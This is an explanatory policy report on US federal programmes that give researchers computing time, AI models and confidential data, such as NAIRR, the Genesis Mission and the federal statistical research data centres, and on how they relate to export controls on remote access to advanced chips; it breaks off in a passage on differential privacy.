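# Federal research-access programmes for data and AI as a way of governing the spread of AI capability

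## Background: federal access programmes, export controls and the spread of AI capability

A research-access programme is a government scheme that gives approved researchers computing time, AI models or data free or below cost. The United States runs several. It also applies export controls to advanced AI chips, so sellers need a government licence to send them to certain countries or companies. Both policies affect who can do advanced AI work, and in the autumn of 2026 the government made a new decision on each within eleven weeks.

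On 1 September the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, announced an operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR is a partnership of federal agencies, universities and companies that offers researchers, teachers and students computing, data, models and training. The centre's award is $35 million over five years, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, and pays for organisation, services and coordination. The partners own the computers. NSF wants the centre to turn a pilot into "a sustained national capability", but the award is temporary and Congress has not put NAIRR into law, as MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reported.

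On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best US chips. But the companies could apparently still rent time on those chips in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours grew to serve them (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the new rule would close this loophole. Exporters will need a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that supplies certain companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Lawyers expected the rule to take effect on publication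 in the Federal Register, which was scheduled for 19 November (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

A researcher in Ohio with a NAIRR award and an engineer in Shenzhen who rents chips in Malaysia both log in to machines that somebody else owns and run jobs on them. NSF subsidises the researcher's access, while BIS wants a licence for the hardware the engineer uses. People disagree about whether these policies work together, partly because it is unclear what the researcher can do with the access.

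### What it takes to build an advanced system

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a new input, such as a question. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further.

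Training and running a model both use compute, the processing power of the chips. Engineers count the total in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Running a language model takes about 2 × N FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word), where N is the number of weights, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also involves working out corrections to the weights, which takes roughly another 4 × N per token. A common rule of thumb therefore puts training at about 6 × N × D FLOP, where D is the number of tokens in the training data.

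Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. One training run therefore uses as much compute as 45 billion answers. The developer's total is higher still, because this estimate leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. Someone with enough compute to use a model all day may still have far too little to train one.

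A developer needs more than compute. Most of what follows concerns two federal programmes, NAIRR and the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy is using the Genesis Mission to join its national laboratories with companies and universities. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets.

- Compute. The programmes hand it out as allocations, each a fixed amount of computing time or credit for one project. Demand is running ahead of supply: the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* found that user numbers and hardware costs were both outpacing public investment. The chip controls act on this ingredient, through chips, servers and the software and technology that go with them.
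- Data. NAIRR and the Genesis Mission both offer datasets. For confidential government records there are the federal research data centres, which are secure data enclaves: approved researchers work in a controlled setting and only checked results leave it. The chip controls don't restrict data of this kind.
- Skilled people. NAIRR's new centre will provide training and user support. In August 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for regional AI hubs, in which it pays for coordination, staff development and faculty training while states, universities, donors and companies pool the computing.
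- An existing model to start from. A team that adapts a trained model avoids most of the cost in the example above. Both programmes include AI models among their resources.

The way a team gets access to an existing model affects how much control the developer keeps. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a controlled service. It can set limits by user and purpose, and close the accounts of users who break the terms. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR in law that senators reintroduced in 2026, would offer "structured access to AI models", according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

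### Three meanings of "widening"

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the first actor to have it to others, who may build it, copy it, buy it or receive access to it from someone else. Access programmes presumably add to diffusion somewhere. But a claim that they widen the field can mean any of these:

- More people can use advanced AI. This takes an account with a service that runs the model, or enough compute to run an open-weight one.
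- More people can study and adapt it. They can test it for flaws, examine its internal workings and train it further on their own data. For most of this they need the weights, or unusually deep access from the developer, plus a moderate amount of compute.
- More people can build it from scratch. They need the compute, the data and the skilled staff together, at a scale that few organisations can pay for.

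A programme can do a lot for one of these and nothing for another. Suppose NAIRR gave every doctoral student in the country credits for a commercial chatbot. Use would widen greatly. Study would widen a little, because students could question the model but not examine its internals. The number of organisations able to build such a model would not change, and the company that sold the credits would have more revenue to spend on its next model. The programme could fairly be called both democratic and a subsidy to a leading firm.

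The CREATE AI Act's sponsors show how easily the meanings are confused. In FedScoop's report, Senator Martin Heinrich spoke of "democratizing access to AI", a goal that wider use alone might meet. Senator Cory Booker wanted to stop a few large companies from shaping the future of AI research by themselves, which seems to require at least independent study, and perhaps independent building as well. Senator Todd Young cited competition with China. His aim doesn't depend on how many American organisations can build advanced AI, as long as some of them stay ahead.

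NSF's goal is more modest than the word "democratizing" might suggest. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reported that Ellen Zegura, then acting head of the agency's computing directorate, said NSF would be "priced out" of the very highest end. She wanted broad access one level down, close enough to the top that a researcher with a promising idea would have a path to testing it at full scale. Under that plan, researchers could study and adapt advanced AI, but building it would stay, at least at first, with organisations that have more money.

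Chip controls, by contrast, restrict the spread of AI capability, but unevenly. They make it harder for a Chinese company to get enough compute for a large training run or to serve a model to millions of customers. They do much less to stop someone in China from downloading an open-weight model and running it on hardware already in the country.

The line between adapting a model and building one is blurred, which makes it hard to regulate by. A small team that trains a strong open-weight model further on a narrow task may come close to the best available performance on that task, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. So a programme far too small to create a new frontier developer (one whose models are at or near the highest capability of the time) could still spread a particular capability that worries people.

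### How the policies developed

- 2020: the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, provided for a task force to plan a national AI research resource.
- January 2023: the Task Force delivered its final report after a year and a half of work. The foreword to NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023) presented the resource as a way to bring in people "from every zip code and every background".
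- January 2024: NSF and 14 other federal agencies began the NAIRR pilot, following an executive order from President Biden. President Trump later revoked that order, but the pilot carried on, and by September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 projects.
- July 2025: the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) recalls it chiefly as a call to remove burdensome regulation. The plan also backed a lasting operations capability for NAIRR and stricter enforcement of chip controls.
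- 24 November 2025: Trump launched the Genesis Mission by Executive Order 14363, with the text in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).
- 1 September 2026: NSF announced the NAIRR operations centre.
- 15 November 2026: BIS released the remote-access rule. It also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme of January 2025 for managing the worldwide spread of computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

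Newer federal documents use "super intelligence" (SI) where older ones use "artificial intelligence", so the "super intelligence (SI) chips" in BIS's November announcement are AI chips. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law allows. The order's stated reason is that current systems far exceed what people had in mind when the older name came into use. A week before signing it, Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

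So far, only the name has changed. The order's text, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed in full, gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system beyond human ability. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts or grants, so both terms will remain in use for years. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, for instance, still listed the "National AI Research Resource Pilot" after the order. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, a UC San Diego article (Hoke, 2026), spelled NAIRR out as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing", which keeps the initials but removes the reference to AI. It is unclear whether NSF has adopted that version.

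### Where the disagreement lies

Four positions on access and control recur in the debate.

- Supporters of wide public access want the government to put compute, models and data within reach of as many researchers as possible, so that a few large companies don't decide alone which research gets done.
- Supporters of conditional access would also open these resources, but would reserve the more dangerous capabilities for vetted people with stated purposes.
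- Supporters of limits on compute regard large collections of chips as the ingredient that a government can most easily count and withhold, and they want it to restrict who obtains them.
- Those who expect diffusion whatever the government does want it to use the time before a dangerous capability becomes common to prepare defences.

Much of the argument between them depends on facts that could in principle be checked. One is whether subsidised allocations come anywhere near the compute needed to build an advanced system. If they fall far short, there is little basis for either the hope or the fear that they will create new builders. Another is whether the allocations reach researchers who had no such resources before, or mainly add to what well-equipped universities already have. The case for conditional access also depends on whether a provider can confine a model, a dataset or a block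 of computing time to the people and uses it has approved.

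## How researchers obtain computing time and models from the government

Researchers ask NAIRR for a quantity of computing time or model credits, rather than money to buy them, and the programme finds a partner that can supply it. The new operations centre will take over this work in stages. Until then, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, separately funded teams will keep the pilot running. Researchers apply under the pilot's rules in the meantime.

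### One request from start to finish

Suppose the researcher in Ohio works at a university and wants to adapt an open-weight language model to spot early signs of a disease in doctors' notes. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes what she has to do.

Her project qualifies because it has an AI component and everyone on the team works through an eligible organisation in the United States. She needs US citizenship only to use a few of the resources. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from a Department of Energy computing centre, lists as eligible universities, non-profits, federal agencies and research centres, state, local and tribal agencies, and startups and small businesses with federal grants. Applicants must give an institutional email address, which in practice excludes people who work alone. Microsoft, which contributes cloud computing,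 uses the same list and encourages teams from rural areas and minority-serving institutions to apply.

The request can be at most three pages long. She describes her goal and method, estimates the resources she needs, explains what help she wants from the provider's staff, and lists every team member, including students. Dahan and colleagues warn applicants not to write it like a grant proposal, and to show their calculations. Her calculation might start with a model of 8 billion weights and notes totalling 1 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, one training run then takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common type of GPU (the chip that does most AI work), might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. One run would take about 33 hours on one chip, and 20 runs with different settings would take about 670, so she asks for 700 GPU hours.

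A researcher who doesn't know how fast her program will run can first apply for a start-up project. This gives her up to three months on one resource, and reviewers decide within two weeks. Teachers have a separate route. In an example from Dahan and colleagues, 150 students each need a large GPU, or half of one, for 10 hours a week over two weeks, so their instructor asks for 3,000 hours. A fourth route, called deep partnerships, pairs a research team with a company that wants to work on the project itself.

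Reviewers read the full research requests in rounds about a month apart, with at least two reviewers for each. They use six criteria:

- fit with the pilot's focus areas
- readiness, and the chance of progress in the near term
- feasibility of the technical approach
- need for the resources
- the team's knowledge and experience
- the resource estimate and the reasons for it

A matching committee, with a representative from every resource provider, then decides where the project should run. It can change the amount or offer a different machine. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to hide their application from the private partners. Applicants who want a company's model credits can't, so a researcher who plans to test a company's model for flaws should presumably expect the company to see the plan.

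The Ohio researcher gets an answer within three months, and setting up her accounts takes another one to three weeks. She then has 12 months to use the allocation, compared with only six under the NAIRR Pilot's first call. She submits a two- or three-paragraph report after one month, another after six, and a three-page report at the end, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. She must also publish her results or otherwise make them public, and release the project's other products as far as possible. These would presumably include the adapted model, unless it might reveal something about the patients.

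### Checks on merit and checks on misuse

At the peer-review stage, the programme's reviewers assess scientific merit by considering whether the method can work and whether the team can carry it out. None of the six criteria concerns misuse, and the outline for the three-page proposal has no question about what harm the results could do.

A question about restrictions is the closest the application comes to screening for misuse. Applicants must disclose export-controlled code, material under the arms-export rules known as ITAR, proprietary datasets and personal health information. Some federal facilities also ask for the team's citizenship. These questions help to prevent leaks of protected material and restrict who can use certain machines. They would flag the patient notes in the Ohio project, but not a proposal by US citizens at a good university to train a model on public data to design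 toxins. A reviewer might well object to that proposal, but the criteria don't require reviewers to check for such risks.

Other safeguards exist outside the review. Universities have boards that oversee human-subjects research and biological safety, though these mostly deal with patients and laboratories, not computing. A company that supplies model credits can apply its own terms of use. The pilot also publishes the name of each project's leader on its website, which should deter people who want to conceal their work.

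The duty to publish makes a project easier to scrutinise, but it also spreads whatever the project produces. US export rules generally don't cover technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish the results, so most NAIRR projects can share their findings with foreign colleagues without a licence. The rules still apply to controlled code that a team brings into a project.

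The missing check probably matters little for small allocations. At $3 an hour, a plausible commercial price for an H100, the 700 hours in the example would cost $2,100. Someone with bad intentions would find it easier to pay that than to submit a plan to reviewers under their own name. The missing check matters more for large allocations and for resources that nobody can rent, such as restricted data.

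The pilot's priorities have also changed. Its first call prioritised projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing systems, making models easier to interpret and defending them against attacks. The 2026 list has six focus areas. One combines interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery, and another covers the development of open-source tools, models and datasets.

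### What the catalogue offers

Here is a selection from the catalogue of January 2026, as Dahan and colleagues present it.

| Kind of resource | Examples | What a researcher can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federally funded supercomputers | DeltaAI in Illinois (456 H100s), Vista in Texas (608 Grace Hopper chips), Expanse AI in San Diego (136 H100s) | Train models, or run open-weight models and alter them |
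| Specialised AI chips | Voyager in San Diego (42 machines with eight Intel Gaudi chips each), Neocortex in Pittsburgh (two Cerebras systems), Argonne's AI Testbed (four different designs) | Test designs other than the usual GPU, and train or run models on them |
| Cloud computing | Jetstream2 in Indiana (360 A100s, federally funded), Microsoft Azure, IBM, Voltage Park | Rent virtual machines with credits |
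| Model services | OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq, SambaCloud | Send requests to a model that the company runs |
| Software and tools | Hugging Face, Databricks, Weights & Biases | Store models, prepare data, keep track of experiments |

Researchers share some of the large systems with users of NSF's older ACCESS programme, which allocates computing for all kinds of science. The Amazon, Google and Nvidia cloud offers were paused at that date.

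The kind of resource affects what a project can study. The Ohio researcher can examine and alter an open-weight model on DeltaAI. OpenAI or Anthropic credits would get her a stronger model, but only under structured access. Groq and SambaCloud credits are less restrictive because both services mostly run open-weight models on their own chips, and researchers can download the weights elsewhere.

### The 2023 plan and what exists now

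The NAIRR Task Force designed a much larger programme and, in its final report, put the cost at $2.6 billion over the first six years. About $2.25 billion would buy computing, data and other resources, and the organisation managing them would get $55 million to $65 million a year. The plan also divided the resource into an open zone for ordinary research and a secure zone for legally protected data.

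Congress never provided money on that scale. NSF's award for the operations centre averages $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the lower figure for management alone, and most of the $2.6 billion was for other things. The pilot has relied instead on machines that agencies had already paid for and on donations from companies. This keeps costs down, but NAIRR can't decide on its own how much it has available for researchers.

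NSF counts over 800 research projects in the NAIRR pilot, while UC San Diego counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The secure zone exists on a small scale. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead a trial called NAIRR Secure, and the catalogue includes an enclave for statistical work on federal data.

The operations centre will build a single national website for requests and link NAIRR to NSF's data programmes. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. NSF's call for proposals described a "lean" organisation that could take on more duties in a later phase if it performs well and NSF has the funds.

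Researchers may get more computing through regional hubs. On 4 August, NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, nearly three times the operations centre's award. The centre will coordinate with the hubs. Each hub depends on its partners for computing, so regions with rich partners could end up with far more computing than regions without them.

NSF's own budget is also in doubt. The White House asked Congress for $4.0 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027, down from about $8.8 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). A cut of that size would make it hard to replace the university machines that NAIRR depends on.

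### The CREATE AI Act in two versions

The CREATE AI Act would put NAIRR into law. Its Senate and House versions differ a good deal on security, and FedScoop's description of the Senate bill as offering "structured access" fits the original House bill better.

The Senate version of U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026), S.4441, would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year. Researchers, teachers and students based in the United States could use it if they belong to a university, a non-profit, a federal body or a small business with federal funding. NSF and the White House science office could make other organisations eligible.

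The bill excludes anyone who works for, or has authority to act for, the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It does not exclude those countries' other citizens, so a Chinese doctoral student at an American university could still apply if she had no such tie to the Chinese state. NAIRR's managers would also have to follow a 2021 presidential memorandum on research security, which deals mainly with undisclosed foreign ties, and appoint someone to oversee compliance.

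S.4441 includes models among the resources but doesn't specify how users should get access to them, and it has no provision for reviewing misuse. It doesn't authorise a specific amount of funding. It would let NSF charge some users as long as a free tier remained.

The House version, H.R.2385, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced in March 2025, went further. U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) called for "structured access" through an application programming interface, which lets a user's software send requests to a model. The managers would have had to set up a review of applications and an audit of research, both covering privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness. They could also have set stricter access rules for riskier resources. A "significant percentage" of the computing would have gone to projects mainly about safety, security and similar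 public-interest topics. These provisions are much closer to conditional access than anything in the pilot's published criteria.

It is uncertain how much of this would become law. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 29 votes to 0. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) replaced the entire introduced text. The committee described the changes as "conforming and technical", a common label for such substitutes that gives little information about any one clause. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists the vote as the bill's latest action, and neither chamber has passed a version.

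NAIRR could also become law through a broader bill that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted. The draft would also put into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. It would override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's unanimous vote suggests that NAIRR has few opponents on its own, but overriding state laws is far more contentious. Combining the two might therefore help or hurt NAIRR's chances of becoming law.

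### The Genesis Mission

NAIRR researchers choose their own questions within broad focus areas, whereas the Genesis Mission pays teams to work on national challenges listed by the government. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies for work on more than 20 challenges in fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy. Other agencies have since joined, including NASA, which has added its own challenges and is exploring how AI could find new results in its 150 petabytes of data.

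Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals, and by October the Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year's group. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) named 12 larger "Phase II" projects, which share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads one of them and will build a computer simulation of its fusion device. A team at UC San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models. Fermilab, a national laboratory, will use AI to design chips that work in space and under heavy radiation.

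A Phase II team therefore gets money as well as access, and in larger amounts than NAIRR could offer. Three projects of average size together cost more than the five-year award for NAIRR's operations centre. In return, the teams work on a problem the government has chosen. A university group with an unusual idea about AI itself would probably do better with NAIRR.

Companies supply much of the Genesis Mission's capacity. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that industry partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens and other support, and that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. The industry figure isn't equivalent to cash, because the value of donated tokens depends on the price a company puts on them.

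The administration requested $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for the Genesis Mission, spread over three offices. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that it can't reach its intended scale without Congress. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

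The Genesis Mission has stricter security terms than the NAIRR pilot, at least on paper. Executive Order 14363 directs the Secretary of Energy to set up procedures for vetting and authorising people who seek access. Outside collaborators who use the mission's datasets, models or computers must meet common cybersecurity standards and comply with rules on classified information, privacy and export controls. Export controls can apply even inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there can count as an export to that person's country.

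The order left the details to the department. The department had until late March 2026 to plan how to protect the datasets, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. As part of the approach, some staff use AI to attack the platform while others defend it, and they make changes based on what they learn, Gil said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. These exercises test whether an intruder could get in, but vetting procedures matter more for controlling what an approved user might do with the platform. The order sets a high standard for vetting without stating what should disqualify a person or a project.

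### Two programmes that subsidise the models themselves

Computing time doesn't help much if there is no suitable model to study. NSF pays for two projects that deal with this directly.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study the internals of large models remotely. To find out how a model reaches an answer, a researcher needs to read the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, and sometimes to change them and see how the answer changes. Researchers can do this with open-weight models but not through an ordinary chat service, and the largest open-weight models are too big for most laboratories to run. A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of ten H100 GPUs.

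The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with a $9 million NSF grant, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines. A researcher uses a free software library called NNsight to write a short program that specifies which of a model's internal numbers to read or alter. NNsight sends the program to NDIF's servers, which run it as part of the model's computation and return the requested results. The researcher doesn't need to download the weights or find hardware to run them, and several people can use the same copy of the model.

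Since the models are open-weight, this arrangement saves money but doesn't keep anything secret. A company could in principle offer something similar for a closed model, letting outsiders study its internals in some depth without releasing the weights. This would suit those who favour conditional access.

The other project creates new models. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia announced support for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, to build open models for scientific research. NSF is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, much of it as computing systems. Ai2 plans to release the training data, code and documentation along with the weights, so that other researchers can check how it made a model and change any part of the process. With only the weights, they could adapt the finished model but would struggle to work out why it behaves as it does.

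NSF's $75 million for Ai2 is more than twice its award for the NAIRR operations centre. It may also affect more people, because anyone can download the resulting models without applying. NAIRR's limits on who may apply therefore don't restrict who can use these models.

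## How researchers obtain confidential federal data

Federal statistical agencies let outsiders study records that could hurt people or firms if they leaked, so for decades the agencies have asked a version of the question "What harm could this project do?" The NAIRR pilot's reviewers don't have to ask that question. Anyone designing conditional access to AI could borrow from the agencies' procedures.

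### From application to published result

Qualified researchers can analyse confidential federal records at Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, most of which are on college campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. For example, an economist studying whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer young workers needs the answers that individual firms gave the Census Bureau, linked to records of who worked for them, because published tables give only totals.

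Researchers apply for confidential federal data through the Standard Application Process portal, a website managed by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which is part of the National Science Foundation. The portal lists 1,564 confidential datasets, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, at least two subject experts read an applicant's proposal, and other staff look for policy problems and disclosure risks and check whether the data exist. The applicant has to show that public data can't answer the research question, that the method is feasible and that the purpose is statistical. The bureau refuses commercial, regulatory and law-enforcement uses. The project must also benefit the bureau in at least one of thirteen listed ways, because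 Title 13, the law on census data, requires it. The bureau decides within twelve weeks, though outside owners of the data may need their own review.

After her project is approved, the researcher undergoes a background check. She gives fingerprints, lists her past addresses and foreign travel, and is interviewed. Foreign nationals can apply, but every applicant must be affiliated with a US institution and have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months. She then swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality and becomes what Georgetown FSRDC (2019) calls an unpaid Census Bureau employee. If she breaks the rules, she may face a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison, according to UIC's *Chicago Research Data Center*. The bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months for this stage. If the project review takes its full twelve weeks, she waits six or seven months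 in total for access to the data.

Researchers at the centres work in locked rooms without phones or internet access. All the centres connect to the same secure server, so colleagues in different cities can share a project space and exchange messages within it. Some experienced researchers can log in from home or the office, but not for Census projects that use tax data. Newcomers have to start in a centre.

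The bureau must check every result before its release. Regression coefficients, which measure how one quantity varies with another, usually pass. Maps, figures for small areas and figures for markets with a few dominant firms need more scrutiny. Even a description of her findings in words may need clearance. She should plan on six weeks for each request. The bureau discourages her from releasing interim figures because they can limit what she may publish later. For example, if one table gives the total payroll of eleven firms and a later table gives the total for ten of them, anyone can subtract to find the eleventh firm's payroll.

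### The Five Safes

Statisticians often describe such arrangements with a checklist called the Five Safes, which Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s.

| Element | Question | Step at a research data centre | Official time or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Review of the proposal | Up to 12 weeks at the Census Bureau |
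| Safe people | Will the researchers keep to the rules? | Background check, oath, training, penalties | At least 3 to 4 months |
| Safe settings | Could someone copy the data out? | Locked room, secure server, no internet | Fees vary by centre |
| Safe data | How much do the records reveal? | Codes that link people's records without using their names | At least $25,000 for each dataset on people that a researcher brings in to link (2024 figure) |
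| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Disclosure review | About 6 weeks per request |

Each check covers risks that others miss. The disclosure review catches honest mistakes, and the locked room stops researchers from deliberately sending the file to someone else. Neither stops a researcher from memorising a company's sales figure and repeating it, so the agencies rely on the background check and the threat of prison to prevent that.

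### The law and the waiting times

Each of the 16 federal statistical agencies used to have its own application procedure for researchers. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, required a common application, standard criteria, deadlines, published performance figures and a right of appeal. The portal for the common application opened in December 2022.

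Agencies mostly review applications within the time limits. In 2025 they took an average of 53 days to review an application for one agency's data (the limit is 84) and 129 days when several agencies had to agree (the limit is 168). Applications that also need approval from outside the system, such as from a state government, have no time limit and have averaged 196 days since the portal opened.

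These averages cover only the review and leave out withdrawn applications. They are also a poor guide to what happens when an agency runs short of staff. NCSES reported that four agencies did in 2025. The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing applications in March. The tax agency's statistics division didn't open its yearly application window, and projects it had approved in 2024 were still on hold because of a hiring freeze. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept open the six datasets that receive about 80% of its applications, suspended the rest, and cancelled nearly all pending and ongoing projects that used the suspended ones. The fourth agency, which runs the national survey on drug use, planned to resume reviews in January 2026.

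The system is also small. Researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 in the portal's first three years. People read every proposal and check every set of results, so a similar system would be hard to run for an AI model's millions of users. It might suit a few hundred research teams that need unusually deep access.

### The National Secure Data Service

Combining records from several agencies is harder because each agency has its own legal terms and often its own computers. In 2017 a federal commission on evidence-based policy proposed a National Secure Data Service to make this easier. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised a five-year demonstration of the service, which NCSES manages. According to NCSES's *Legislation and Alignment*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later called for building a secure computing environment and a public entry point for AI uses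 of restricted data through the demonstration.

The National Secure Data Service is still unfinished. Its July 2026 leaflet, *America's Data in Action*, still carried the words "Coming soon!" and promised a chatbot to help people find government data, tools for cleaning datasets and a secure enclave. In August NCSES was still evaluating a prototype of the enclave, according to its *About the NSDS*. Part of the delay may stem from work on the test version, which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, built under contract. America's DataHub's *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service* recorded that a late contract and a tight timetable for security approval left less time for the rest of the work.

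The demonstration has made more progress on methods that reduce the need to hand over raw records. NCSES's *Core Features and Prototypes* describes three:

- Privacy-preserving record linkage. Two agencies can, for example, turn names and birth dates into scrambled codes with the same secret key, then match the codes. Neither shows the other its list of names. Two pilots have succeeded.
- Secure multiparty computation. Several organisations jointly calculate a result without revealing their own inputs. A pilot is testing this on data from a government agency and private companies.
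- Synthetic data. Software generates artificial records with statistical patterns similar to the real ones. A researcher can develop her method on these, and may not need the confidential file at all.

An AI developer could likewise use synthetic data to test training code before requesting access to real patients' records. But synthetic records keep only the patterns that their designer chose to preserve or that the generating software picked up, so a model trained on them could miss the rare cases doctors care about most.

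### What became of the secure part of NAIRR

The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have led NAIRR Secure, the NAIRR pilot's trial for confidential data, since January 2024. The Department of Energy announced in *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024) that Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, would stay open until October 2024 to support NAIRR Secure. Summit's users could also use CITADEL, a system that Oak Ridge and the Department of Veterans Affairs developed for analysing veterans' health records securely.

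According to OpenMined's *One Year In*, researchers at Oak Ridge used NAIRR Secure resources to develop models that help automate cancer reports, and used synthetic data to get round the limits of health-privacy law. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, is a partner in the NAIRR pilot.

There is little evidence that NAIRR Secure grew much after that. In January 2026 the NAIRR Pilot website described working groups for allocations, the web portal and user experience, but none for secure research. The only federal enclave that Dahan and colleagues listed that month was the National Secure Data Service's prototype. NSF still named NAIRR Secure as a focus area in July, but ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, which described the new centre's duties in September, mentioned no secure component. NAIRR Secure seems to have continued as a category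 with some projects in it, but to have fallen well short of the secure zone that the Task Force planned in 2023.

Lack of demand probably isn't the problem. One of the pilot's six focus areas begins with "Applying AI to use, share, or integrate sensitive data". AI researchers at a 2024 NSF workshop reported that confidential datasets are very hard to share between institutions, which severely limits work on real problems (Gil and Jha, 2024, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*).

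Some universities have built their own enclaves in the meantime. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which now leads NAIRR's operations centre, opened one in June 2026 for NIH's controlled data, including genetic records (Bruch, 2026, *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research*). The San Diego staff therefore know how to run such a system, but it is unclear whether anyone will pay them to offer one nationally.

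### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Much of the data-centre procedure would also work for AI. A provider can check who a researcher is, approve one purpose, keep model weights on its own servers and record what she does there. The Five Safes are harder to apply to a model's outputs.

A disclosure officer can check every number in a regression table, which might contain 200. The officer can't check the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier NAIRR example this way, because no individual weight means anything to a reader. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, and an officer could test the model with thousands of questions and still miss a question that makes it reproduce a patient's notes.

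Differential privacy is a partial answer. The developer adds random noise during training, so that no single record can have much effect on the result. In its basic form, a training method M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

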